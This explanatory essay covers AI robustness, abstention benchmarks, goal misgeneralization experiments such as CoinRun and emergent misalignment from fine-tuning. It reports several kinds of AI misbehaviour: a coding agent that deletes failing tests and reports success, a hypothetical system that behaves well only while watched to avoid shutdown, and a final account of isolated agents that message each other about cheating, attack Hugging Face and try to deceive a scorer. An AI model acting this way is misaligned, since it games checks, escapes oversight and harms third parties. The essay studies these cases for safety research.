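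The division by α makes the estimate sensitive to chance. If the mixed sample gave 73.5 per cent instead of 72.5, the estimated share of missed aliens would be 15 per cent instead of 5. The theorem therefore requires large samples to guarantee, with 95 per cent confidence, that a detector whose threshold is set to catch 95 per cent of aliens will catch at least 90 per cent. Each collection needs about 315,000 items if α is 10 per cent, and about 35 million if α is 1 per cent. Liu and colleagues found that much less data was enough in practice. But in a simulation where they aimed to detect 98 per cent of aliens, the detector caught only 71 per cent on average with 100 items in each collection and α at 1 per cent. It caught about 98 per cent with 10,000 items and α at 50 per cent.

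A better anomaly detector reduces false alarms but does not change the guaranteed detection rate. On six standard datasets, the false alarm rate ranged from 3.6 to 26.9 per cent, and it was higher on images. Engineers who do not know α can use an upper limit, as long as aliens tend to get higher anomaly scores than familiar items. This is safe but can cause many more false alarms. Overestimating α by one percentage point or less raised the detection rate by 1 to 5 points and the false alarm rate by 1 to 34 points.

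The guarantee also assumes that future aliens come from the same distribution as those in the mixed sample, so the method handles unlabelled things only if they already appear in the data. This assumption is reasonable for a survey of similar streams, where the same leaves and worms keep turning up. It fails if somebody invents a new kind of vehicle after engineers have collected the sample. Liu and colleagues said that it does not make sense against an adversary, who can choose aliens to get past the detector.

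### Searching for confident errors

Lakkaraju and colleagues looked for errors like the one on the white dog by having a person check some of the system's confident answers. Since checking takes time, they had to choose carefully which answers to check. They assumed that confident errors occur in clusters, and that the available features can distinguish one cluster from another. Without the second assumption, no algorithm could do better than a blind search.

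The method first sorts the confident answers into groups with similar features and similar confidence, then treats the groups like slot machines with unknown odds. Finding an error earns a reward of one point, minus a small penalty for the person's time. After one check from each group, the method repeatedly picks the group with the highest sum of its average reward so far and a bonus for groups rarely tried. Each check also removes an item from its group, so the method gives less weight to old results from a group that is running out.

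One experiment used 25,000 photographs of cats and dogs, with a classifier trained only on black dogs and on cats that were not black. The method then searched for errors among the photographs that the classifier labelled "cat" with more than 65 per cent confidence, and a person could check a fifth of them. One group turned out to be mostly white chihuahuas, another brown dogs and another white cats. The method soon sampled often from the two groups of dogs and rarely from the white cats, which the classifier had seen in training. It came closer to the best possible search than checking photographs at random, those with the least confident answers, or those least like the training data.

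That last comparison shows why the two meanings of "unknown unknown" matter in practice. Looking for unusual inputs, which is essentially anomaly detection, did worse than the new method at finding confident errors, even though it had access to the training data and the new method didn't use it. But the new method can find errors only among inputs that engineers have already collected, and only where a person knows the right answer. In three of the four datasets, the researchers had created the blind spots by removing groups of examples. In the fourth, they trained the classifier on reviews of electronics and tested it on reviews of books.

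### Causes, portfolios and larger models

Dietterich had three other proposals for coping with unknown unknowns. One was to use causal models, which represent causes and effects rather than correlations. A model that represents rain as a cause of wet roads can still predict them in a new city, whereas a model that relies on the correlation between umbrellas and wet roads might fail where people use umbrellas against the sun. Causal models carry over to new situations only if the same causes matter there.

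Dietterich also suggested portfolios, which combine several ways of doing a task. His example was SATzilla, a program that chooses among other programs for solving logic problems. On a benchmark of 1,490 problems, it solved 92 per cent within the time limit, while the best of three individual programs solved 80 per cent. SATzilla can check whether it has found a solution, which a group of classifiers usually cannot do. Dietterich also wanted systems to have several kinds of knowledge. For example, one can recognise an arch of toy blocks by its shape, or by having to change hands to push a toy car through it, and the second test still works when the arch has an unusual shape.

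Finally, he proposed expanding the model. He thought a model of everything was impossible, but existing systems failed mainly because they had "a model of almost nothing". Each addition can introduce an error that spreads through the system's reasoning, so engineers have to keep testing the larger model.

### What neural networks detect

By 2024, the results for neural networks were mixed. Dietterich reported a test with photographs from 80 known and 20 novel classes. It measured the chance that a novel image gets a higher anomaly score than a familiar one, where guessing gives 0.5. Two methods based on distance and isolation, applied to the network's internal features, achieved 0.51 and 0.44. A much simpler method achieved 0.72 on this test and between 0.73 and 0.91 on others. It takes the network's highest raw score, before conversion into probabilities, and treats a low value as a sign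 of novelty. In the earlier three-class example, it would separate the stonefly, with a score of 12, from the leaf, with a score of 5.

Dietterich and a colleague called their explanation the familiarity hypothesis. A network learns features that help it tell the known classes apart, and a novel object activates fewer of them. On this view, an elephant scores as novel because its head does not activate the features of any known animal, and its trunk and tusks play no part. To test this, they blurred the objects in photographs and recorded how each feature changed. As the hypothesis predicted, most of the highest raw score came from features that weakened when the object was blurred and that counted in favour of the predicted class.

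This kind of detection predictably misses unfamiliar features. A network that has learned to recognise elephants will classify an elephant with wings as an ordinary elephant, because all the familiar features are present and it has no feature for wings. A familiar animal half hidden behind a tree may set off a false alarm because some of its features are missing.

Dietterich thought that foundation models, which learn from as much data as developers can find, greatly improve the features. Such a model would be much more likely to represent an unfamiliar vehicle as something distinct. In his view, these models let a system model nearly everything its designers know about, which weakens his 2016 argument about data. But the knowledge they learn may be unreliable, and they still leave out whatever nobody knows yet.

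### Whether language models recognise what they don't know

A language model that confidently gives a wrong answer makes the kind of error that Lakkaraju and colleagues were looking for, and it can avoid this by abstaining. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets and found that larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Training models to reason step by step made them 24 per cent worse at abstaining on average, even in mathematics and science. A carefully written instruction helped but did not solve the problem.

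The benchmark in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) covers six reasons for not answering: missing information, answers nobody knows, false premises, subjective questions, ambiguous questions and answers that have changed since training. Each dataset also includes answerable questions, so a model cannot do well by always declining.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models can answer a problem even when their internal activity reflects that it is unsolvable, so detection alone does not make them abstain. Developers can train models to abstain, and *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II* (2026) cites work in which 7-billion-parameter models trained this way sometimes did better than base models ten times as large. But *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) notes that such training can make models decline too often, or fail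 to stop them from guessing.

Many scoring rules also reward guessing. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise, a guess with a 20 per cent chance of being right scores 0.2 points on average, while abstaining scores zero. If a wrong answer loses a point, the same guess scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average. The benchmark AA-Omniscience penalises wrong guesses. It also measures a model's hallucination rate, which is how often the model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. When the benchmark was launched, Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, reported that Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest rate, 28 per cent. The rates for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were over three times as high, although both were among the most accurate models.

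Scores have improved quickly since. When GPT-5.5 was among the leading models, the highest overall score in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* was 33. GPT-6 Astra later led the table with 44, and Gemini 4 Carbon leads a newer version with 54. Models also answer more questions correctly, with the best accuracy rising from 57 to 68 per cent over the same period, so the higher scores do not by themselves show better judgement about when to abstain. A low hallucination rate alone can also mislead, because a model can achieve one by declining almost every question it can't answer correctly, however few it can. In the table that GPT-6 Astra led, the lowest rate, 1 per cent, belonged to a model with about a billion parameters. *CalibraRL* (October 2026) still describes models as often overconfident and reliable confidence estimates as hard to get on difficult tasks.

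### Preparing for what nobody can name

An obvious objection to this line of research is that nobody can prepare for something they cannot name. Once engineers have described a danger well enough to test for it, it is no longer an unknown unknown.

Anomaly detection is a partial answer because it only needs a description of familiar inputs. The insect system can reject a leaf without a concept of leaves. But it needs features that distinguish the leaf from familiar insects, and the winged elephant example shows that it may lack them.

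Caution also helps when nobody knows what the danger is. Kumar quotes Dietterich's rule of thumb that "removing energy from the system is a good idea", so a car that encounters something strange might slow down and pull over. But if the strange thing is snow covering an icy road, braking hard could cause a crash, and the car also has to consider the traffic behind it.

Redundancy can protect a system even when nothing detects the threat. People carry two copies of most genes, and natural selection has favoured organisms that survived threats they had no model of. Adding a second method to a machine helps only if the two methods fail in different cases. For example, ten classifiers that saw only black dogs in training would probably agree that a white dog is a cat.

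People can also learn from surprises that do no harm. Dietterich described a car that is supposed to stay two metres away from pedestrians. A pedestrian jumps out of its way, and the car records that it kept its distance. An engineer who asked what would have happened if the pedestrian had stood still would find a fault that the car's records do not show. Dietterich recommended keeping the design process "on standby" so that engineers can quickly change a system when they find such a danger.

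The objection is right that no system can be ready for everything, but some useful precautions can still be taken in advance. All of these safeguards depend on something looking unusual, on a safer action being available, or on another method getting a different answer. When a system has the wrong goal, none of these conditions may hold, because it can pursue that goal in familiar surroundings. Dietterich told Kumar that the big risk with AI, as with any software, is that "we build the wrong system". His example was HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which he thought was doing what its programmers had told it to do rather than going rogue.

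## Whether a misaligned goal is a failure of robustness

There is a simple argument that a misaligned goal is a failure of robustness, which would make building the wrong system and building an unreliable one the same mistake. If a system behaves as its designers intended throughout training and does harm only after its situation changes, it has generalized badly from the cases it learned from to new ones, which is the kind of failure robustness research is about.

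Researchers have classified misaligned goals both as a failure of robustness and as a separate problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Google's DeepMind, treated one route to a wrong goal as a strict subset of generalization failures. But *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), a roadmap that Steinhardt co-wrote, listed robustness, a system's ability to withstand hazards, separately from alignment, people's ability to steer it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) had also sorted research problems by whether they came from a wrong objective. The label matters less than whether the argument's premises are true and whether the methods that make a system robust would also correct its goal.

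### The argument inside the AI risk community

The AI risk community had used this reasoning itself. Yudkowsky, for example, warned that a superintelligence could get its goals wrong the way the tank classifier did.

The tank story is probably not true. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects contradictory versions going back to 1992. In some, the network has to tell American tanks from Russian ones, and it may instead learn to detect the weather, the angle of the shadows or how the film was developed. The essay traces the legend to a speculative question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s. It also argues that the story exaggerates the danger of biased data and distracts from larger risks, such as systems that optimise the wrong utility function. On that view, the story is a poor illustration of a misaligned goal even if it happened.

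Shah and colleagues cite two better documented classifiers with the same fault. One was more likely to call a skin lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the photograph, and the other predicted pneumonia partly from which hospital had taken the X-ray.

Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, applied the tank story to machines that learn values from labelled examples. Suppose the examples give high ratings to happy people and low ratings to people who suffer pointlessly. The simplest rule that fits may be that human-shaped things that proclaim their happiness are valuable, and a machine following this rule might build animatronic puppets. The trainers could prevent this by including examples of puppets rated as worthless, but they might not think to include any.

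He therefore wanted a system to detect where its examples leave a question open, and to ask about it. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* describes how a person given the tank photographs would point out that the two sets differ in brightness as well as in tanks, and ask which difference was meant. Liang's "don't know" method uses a similar idea, answering only when the rules that fit the data agree. But examples leave almost every question open. Soares imagined a machine that spends one week asking about wind patterns and another asking about elevation, and asks whether people need brains only long after its programmers have lost interest.

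*Context disaster*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, compares testing a weak system to drawing from one barrel, and the behaviour of a much more capable system to draws from a second barrel. Draws from the first may be informative about the second, but they give no statistical guarantee. Reliability researchers and the AI risk community both knew this limit of held-out tests. Reliability researchers concluded that systems should generalize better or detect when they can't, while the AI risk community concluded that good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of a good goal.

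### When skills carry over and the goal does not

A system can fail in new conditions because its skills break down, or because it keeps its skills but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The second kind of failure is called goal misgeneralization, and it occurs when the system's goal coincided with the intended one only in training.

| | Intended goal carries over | Intended goal does not carry over |
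|---|---|---|
| **Skills carry over** | The system works as intended | Goal misgeneralization: it competently does something else |
| **Skills do not carry over** | It aims at the right thing and fails | It breaks down and pursues nothing in particular |

Shah and colleagues illustrated this with an agent in a simulated world that has to visit coloured spheres in a particular order, which it isn't told. It earns a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one, and in training it can follow an expert bot that visits them correctly. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, so its skills had failed. When they replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always took a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully around the obstacles, collecting repeated penalties, and did far worse than an agent moving at random. It could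 observe its past rewards, so in principle it had the information to realise that something was wrong.

The two cells in the bottom row are hard to tell apart in practice, because an agent that achieves nothing coherent gives little evidence of what it was aiming at. Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization requires that the model is capable of the intended task in the new setting but that its behaviour fits a different task. They provisionally counted a model as capable of a task if a little extra tuning would make it good at it. The definition does not require the model to contain a representation of a goal or to want anything.

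Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, offered a statistical definition. They compare how probable a system's path is under two hypotheses. Under one, the system is an agent heading for some goal, averaged over all the goals it might have. Under the other it is a "device", which follows fixed rules about what to do on seeing each thing. Goal misgeneralization occurs if:

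p(path | agent) > p(path | device), on average, and the reward is low

They checked this on paths they had constructed in a 20 by 20 grid. The calculation gave a 99.99 per cent probability that an agent had made the paths that headed efficiently to where the goal used to be, and a 7 per cent probability for paths that wandered at random until they hit a memorised route. The method separates the two failures correctly here, but it quickly becomes impossible to compute as problems get larger, and somebody has to specify the possible goals in advance.

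### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues also gave the first experimental demonstrations in trained neural networks. The best known uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only way to score. The researchers trained an agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all with the coin at the far right next to a wall. Then they tested it on levels with the coin in a random place the agent could reach.

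The agent still dodged the enemies and crossed the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Its reward had been correct throughout training, but running to the right had earned exactly the same points as going for the coin, so training favoured neither.

Varying the coin's position during training largely removed the problem. When the coin was placed randomly in 2 per cent of the 100,000 training levels, the agent went for it far more often, and more variation helped further. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of a level could find it anywhere in the level.

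An agent that runs to the right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so Langosco and colleagues worked out how often their agent would miss an invisible coin. It missed the visible coin somewhat less often, even when it had trained only with coins at the end of the level. Shah and colleagues found almost no difference in reward between visible and invisible coins. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper on the same game, suggests that a small advantage may come from skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Either way, the coin had little influence on where the agent went.

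It is less clear what the agent was pursuing instead. Like many such systems, it has one part that chooses actions and another that estimates how promising each position is. Across 950 images, the estimates were much higher at the end of a level, and the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference. The estimates peaked just before the wall, so the researchers built levels with a wall that the agent could walk through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and walked through it every time, leaving the position with the highest estimates. The two parts had learned different substitutes for the coin. "The agent's goal was to go right" is therefore a good summary of its behaviour, but the agent need not contain any one thing that corresponds to that goal.

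The CoinRun experiment also bears on Hibbard's objection in *Reply to AIRisk* that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning with one particular algorithm. Hibbard described reinforcement learning as a framework that separates a system's motives from its means. This is true of the mathematics, in which the reward and the agent's behaviour are separate functions, but training produces only the behaviour. In CoinRun, the reward stayed correct, and the trained agent still ran past the coin.

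In another test, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89 per cent of the time. Its training did not determine whether colour or shape mattered, just as the Army's photographs did not determine whether the task was to recognise tanks or weather. To this extent, misaligned goals and failures of robustness are a single problem. Many rules fit the training data, the training procedure has biases that favour some of them, and only new conditions show which one the system has learned.

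### After the game experiments

These experiments used small networks in simple worlds, and many of the examples came from researchers who were trying to produce the failure. Shah and colleagues said that such examples give little information about how likely the failure is in practice. But they also found it outside reinforcement learning, in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They gave Gopher ten worked examples of sums with two unknown variables, each with questions asking the user for the two values before the answer. When they then gave it sums with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, it still produced a question first ("What's 6?").

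Other researchers worked on remedies. The 2023 *CoinRun* paper reports that an agent went for the coin after further training on the new levels without reward. This is an advance on needing correct rewards for every new situation, but engineers must still have the new levels available, which is also the main limitation of methods for correcting ordinary distribution shift.

More recent work keeps the distinction and extends it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) treats a wrongly specified goal and goal misgeneralization as the two general ways in which training on rewards could produce a misaligned agent, and notes that both can occur in one system. It also suggests that reward tampering can be a kind of goal misgeneralization. The 2025 and 2026 papers on reward models that favour flattery or confidence complicate the distinction further. When a learned reward picks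 up the wrong feature, the reward model has generalized badly, which is a failure of robustness, and the language model trained on it then has a badly specified objective.

de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, described learning values as a generalization problem from the start. People care about far more than they ever show in their actions, so a machine has to predict the rest from a limited sample. He argued that this is possible because human values have a rational structure, which lets a machine infer some values from others as well as from behaviour. If someone avoids a food only because they think it is unhealthy, for instance, then one can predict how they will feel about it after learning that it is harmless. If he is right, machines could generalize about values much better than they would by copying surface patterns, though inferring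 values is still not the same as acting on them.

### Wrong goals that need no change of surroundings

Some wrong goals cause bad behaviour in training too. Russell's vacuum cleaner can start dumping dirt in its first session, on the carpet its designers chose. Langosco and colleagues use the score to tell the two cases apart. The cleaner's unwanted behaviour earns a high score, so its reward is wrong, whereas the CoinRun agent scores badly on the reward that trained it, so it has misgeneralized. Methods that take the objective as given can help, at most, with misgeneralization.

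The test works only if somebody knows what the reward would have been. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model that explained in detail how to steal from a grocery shop, even though OpenAI had tuned it to be helpful, truthful and harmless. Perhaps it had seen mostly innocent questions in training and learned to be informative whatever the question. But OpenAI had told the people who rated its answers to put helpfulness first, so they might have preferred this answer, in which case the reward was at fault. One of the model's developers guessed that the ratings for such questions had been inconsistent, and Shah and colleagues left the case open.

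A system can also cause the change in conditions itself. In one of their experiments, an agent earns rewards by chopping down trees in a small simulated forest. New trees grow faster when more are standing, so the best policy is to chop sparingly when trees are scarce. The agent never stops learning, and nobody alters its environment. At first it moves at random and rarely fells anything, so there are usually ten trees, and every improvement in its chopping brings more reward. Throughout this period, "chop as fast as possible" and "chop sustainably" lead to the same behavior. Then the agent becomes good enough to clear the forest, and in most runs it does. Its reward stays close to zero for a long time before it learns to chop sustainably. In a version where trees could not grow back once they were all gone, the agent wiped them out permanently.

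Counting the agent's own skill as one of the changed conditions would save the argument, but then almost any behaviour that appears late would qualify as a failure under changed conditions, because something is always different by then. The premise would be hard to refute, but engineers could no longer use it to decide what to test. They can collect night-time photographs before a car drives at night, but they cannot easily collect examples of what a system will do with abilities it does not have yet. This is also why Bostrom's treacherous turn is so hard to test for.

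A system may also competently pursue the wrong goal without encountering anything that looks strange. Shah and colleagues trained another agent to collect apples in a world with monsters, where it could pick up shields for protection. Its training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present. In tests of 200 steps, it destroyed the monsters and then kept collecting shields it no longer needed, at the expense of apples. Every object it saw was familiar, and only the absence of monsters was new. An anomaly detector might detect that absence but would have no basis for classifying it as dangerous. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps encountered worlds without monsters during training and behaved almost exactly like agents trained on the full 200.

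Some methods that usually improve generalization could make the problem worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system that plans with two learned models, one that predicts the results of actions and one that scores them. If the predictions are poor, the system acts incompetently in new conditions, and better predictions help. But if the scores are systematically wrong, better predictions let it plan more competently for the wrong goal. Competence similarly lowered the score in the anti-expert example, where an agent that did nothing would usually have scored 0 or 1 and the agent with working skills ended up well below zero.

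### Why false beliefs are easier to correct than wrong values

Steinhardt had argued in *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems* that machines acquire knowledge more easily than values. Soares gave a reason in a talk at Google, which MIRI published as *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*. If a system's model of the world is accurate in training but wrong afterwards, the system will probably score worse by its own objective, so it has an incentive to improve the model. The damage also tends to be limited, because a system with false beliefs is bad at carrying out its plans. But if the system's values match people's in training and diverge afterwards, it scores no worse by its own objective and remains just as effective.

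Suppose a robot is meant to fetch milk. If its map puts the shop in the wrong street, it comes home empty-handed and has a reason to fix the map. If it has learned to fetch anything in a white carton, it comes home with cream and records a success. The robot can find out in many ways that its map is wrong, but only somebody who wanted milk can show it that cream is the wrong thing to fetch.

A wrong goal, unlike a bad map, may also affect whether the system accepts correction. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, pointed out that a machine learning new values already has some, which can make it unwilling to learn or inclined to manipulate the process. He found a full solution for agents that assign probabilities to different utility functions, but thought this class of agents might be too narrow. In Soares's puppet example, a machine that rates puppets highly could predict that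 more training would lower those ratings and leave it with fewer puppets. It would then have a reason to remove the part of itself that learns values, if it could.

This is the best argument for treating the two problems separately, but the asymmetry has exceptions in both directions. The tree-chopping agent eventually recovered because it kept receiving the correct reward and learning from it. The agent that followed the anti-expert could also see its penalties, but it kept following. False beliefs can last indefinitely if they never affect the score. Correcting either kind of error depends on correct feedback reaching the system before the damage is permanent, and on the system learning from it. Beliefs about roads and shops usually meet these conditions without anyone's help, but for goals people have to arrange them, and a sufficiently capable system with the wrong goal might have reasons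 to stop people from doing so.

### Four hard cases

| Case | What changes before the harm | What happens to the system's skills | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car told to reach the airport as quickly as possible | Nothing has to | They work | Wrongly specified goal |
| Tank classifier | The weather no longer matches the tanks | They fail, at least for finding tanks | Lack of robustness |
| CoinRun agent | The coin moves | They carry over | Both: goal misgeneralization |
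| System that behaves well only while observed | Nobody is watching | They carry over | Wrong goal |

Dietterich's car would speed even on the roads it trained on. It would score well by the instruction it was given, and a better model of the road would mainly help it go faster. Its speeding counts as a failure of robustness only because Dietterich included misspecified goals in his definition. But the same command could also lead to goal misgeneralization. If a car learned what "as quickly as possible" means from journeys in heavy traffic, where no car could go fast, it might behave perfectly until it reached an empty motorway.

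It is hard to say whether the tank classifier had a misaligned goal or only learned the wrong rule. Shah and colleagues are willing to say that a classifier that relies on rulers has the misgeneralized goal of detecting rulers, and one could say that the tank classifier had the goal of detecting clouds. Langosco and colleagues thought that skills and goals are difficult to separate in systems that only label things. A network that sorts photographs takes no actions and makes no plans, so saying that it has a goal adds little to saying that it learned the wrong rule. That would change if somebody used the network to define success for a system that does act, which was Yudkowsky's fear about a network trained to recognize smiling faces.

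The CoinRun agent fits every step of the argument. Its reward was correct, it behaved badly after its surroundings changed, and more varied training fixed the problem. For goals like this one, reliability researchers and the AI risk community were working on the same problem, and a method such as Liang's could also help. "Go right" and "get the coin" require different actions once the coin is in the middle of the level, so a system that tracked both possible goals could stop and ask. Shah and colleagues recommend this kind of caution, but they warn that a system that waits until every possible rule gives the same answer may hardly act at all.

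Shah and colleagues imagine two very capable systems that are indistinguishable in training. One does the task as intended. The other has a different goal and behaves well only while observed, because it knows that its developers will shut it down if it misbehaves. In their example, a coding AI has learned to get people to click the button that accepts its code. Writing useful code is the best way to do this until it can steal money and bribe them. Shah and colleagues consider this particular story quite implausible, but know of no technical reason to rule out a catastrophe of this kind.

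Formally this is still a distribution shift, from observed to unobserved, and the definition of goal misgeneralization covers it. But more varied training, which fixed the CoinRun agent, may not work here, because the system behaves well in every situation it recognises as training. Engineers could disguise some tests as ordinary use, but this helps only while the system can't tell the difference. Such a system must represent, somewhere in its calculations, that people do not want what it is planning, and Shah and colleagues suggest looking for that representation. Researchers might find it by examining the calculations directly or by training other models to expose it, though a system able to deceive its developers might learn to evade those methods too.

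## Telling unreliable behaviour from a wrong goal in current systems

Suppose a company asks a coding agent, a language model that can run commands and edit files, to fix a program that fails one of its tests. The agent deletes the test and reports that everything passes. It may have misread the request, or its training may have given it the goal of making the tests pass by any means. A clearer request would fix the first problem but might not fix the second.

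In the summer of 2026 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, urged AI companies to log such incidents and investigate the worst of them. According to The Decoder, it wanted investigators to establish which "motives" were behind the misbehaviour and how training and deployment had produced them. An engineer can test for a motive by treating it as a claim about what would change the behaviour.

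The simplest check is to run the same task repeatedly. An agent that deletes the test in 19 runs out of 20 has a systematic fault, while one that breaks something different each time isn't steadily pursuing anything. The skill the behaviour requires also matters. An agent could delete a file by mistake, but one that also alters the log to hide the deletion must have represented, in some form, that somebody would object.

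Engineers can also correct the agent by telling it to leave the tests alone. If it had misread the request, that should be enough. If its goal is to pass the tests, it may keep the test and rewrite the program to recognise it and return the expected answer. Engineers can also change the incentives, for example by making the bug easy to fix. If the agent then fixes the bug honestly, it was probably deleting tests only as a way to pass.

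Each kind of evidence can mislead. A tank classifier that relies on the weather has no plans, but it gives the same wrong answer every time it sees the same cloudy photograph. An agent in a long conversation may ignore a correction because it has lost track of it. A system that behaves well only while observed would pass all of these tests if it recognised them as tests.

### Steady errors and scattered ones

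Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turned consistency into a measurement. They gave a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

incoherence = total variance / total error

Bias is the distance between a model's average result and the correct one, and variance is how widely its results scatter around that average. Hägele and colleagues interpret bias as consistent pursuit of the wrong goal, and variance as the behaviour of a "hot mess" that pursues no goal consistently.

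In the coding experiments, each result was a record of which tests the agent's program passed. Suppose two agents repeatedly attempt a task with four tests. Agent A always fails the same test, and agent B fails one at random each time.

| | Error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 25% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Agent B | 25% | 6.25% | 18.75% | 75% |

If an agent passes a test in a share p of its runs, its error on that test is 1 − p, which is the sum of a squared bias of (1 − p)² and a variance of p(1 − p). Agent B passes each test three-quarters of the time, so its squared bias is 0.25² and its variance is 0.75 × 0.25.

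The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 models, with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, faults in real software, and questions about AI risk. For the multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula based on probabilities.

The models' errors were more incoherent on questions they reasoned about for longer. Harder questions take longer, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. The longer half of the attempts was substantially more incoherent than the shorter half, although accuracy was similar. Sonnet 4 answered one question about being disconnected differently almost every time.

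The effect of model size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer mistakes overall, and their remaining mistakes on easy questions were more consistent. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. In another experiment, the researchers trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As network size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, which suggests that the networks learned the right target before they learned to approach it steadily.

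Whether an error is bias or variance also affects the remedy. When the researchers averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each science question, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, and bias did not change. Averaging is of little use for irreversible actions, such as deleting a database, because the agent cannot go back and try again.

Hägele and colleagues predicted from these results that failures of advanced AI would sometimes resemble industrial accidents and would be less likely to involve consistently pursuing a wrong goal. One reason for caution is that a consistent error need not come from a wrong goal. Agent A might be cheating on its fourth test, or it might have an outdated belief about how some software works.

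The measure also depends on how often a model succeeds. For a single test, incoherence is p(1 − p) / (1 − p), which simplifies to p, the pass rate. An agent that improves from never passing to passing half the time therefore goes from 0 to 50 per cent incoherent, although its aim may be the same. Something similar may contribute to the trend on the hardest questions, where larger models improved fastest. It is less likely to explain the difference between long and short attempts, because their accuracy was similar.

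Hägele and colleagues raised another limitation themselves. Bias has two sources, which they wrote as a sum:

bias = gap between behaviour and the training objective + gap between the training objective and the intended one

They believed the second gap was negligible in their tasks, which have agreed right answers. But they worried that it would come to dominate where developers specify the objective badly, because the other sources of error shrink as models become more capable. Their prediction is therefore weakest in the cases that most concerned the AI risk community. The method also requires a correct answer to measure against, so it is hard to apply to an agent with an open-ended job.

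### Narrow training with broad effects

Developers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised set of examples. This can have a surprising effect called *emergent misalignment*. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning a language model on insecure code could make it broadly misaligned, as *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) recounts. The bad behaviour appeared in its answers to open-ended questions unrelated to programming, about power, harm and social views.

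Betley and colleagues later distinguished this effect from a jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to drop its refusals. The fine-tuned model can still refuse direct harmful requests while its answers to open-ended questions get worse. Other researchers produced the effect by fine-tuning Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports. They could do so even when they trained only a single rank-1 adapter, a very small addition to the network.

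The result resembles a failure of robustness because the model was trained on examples about one subject and gives bad answers about others. But the model has not simply broken down, since it can still recognise and refuse a harmful request.

A wrong goal doesn't explain the behaviour well either. A model with the goal of causing harm would have little reason to refuse harmful requests, unless it was hiding that goal. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also describe the misalignment as broad but uneven, with some questions affected more than others.

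The bias and variance test would not reliably distinguish unreliable behaviour from a wrong goal. Suppose a fine-tuned model gives a hostile answer to a question one time in five, and researchers score each answer as acceptable or not. By the formula for a single test, its incoherence is 80 per cent, which suggests unreliable behaviour. But a random fault would be unlikely to produce hostility that often.

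Zhang and colleagues looked for an explanation in the model's internal activity. From the activity that the questions produced before fine-tuning, they could predict detailed alignment scores after it, so part of the pattern existed before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also changed the activity in similar ways for the training examples and the unrelated questions, which suggests that the narrow examples altered something the model uses much more widely.

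They also tried different training schedules, but found no strong case of a model that learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned. Other researchers have tried to prevent the broad effect by adding a fine-tuning penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Much as in goal misgeneralization, the training examples fit both a narrow lesson about code and a broad one about how to behave, but the model learns something closer to a general tendency than a particular goal.

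### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into software through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden "flag" as proof. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research, describes how about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to leave each other messages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, many of them about ways to cheat. Between 11 and 13 July about 700 of the agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

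Many of the tasks were impossible because the specified weakness gave no way to break in. The agents soon worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But after reading a paper about ExploitGym, they expected an automatic scorer to check their records and fail any agent that had obtained the flag improperly. OpenAI had not included this check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flag. Instead they spent days trying to deceive the scorer they expected.

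METR looked for motives in the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked. Of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour, 97 expressed interest in the scorer, and 89 in finding solutions or records of other attempts. Twenty-one mentioned helping other agents. An AI system assigned these labels, and METR did not have time to check them closely.

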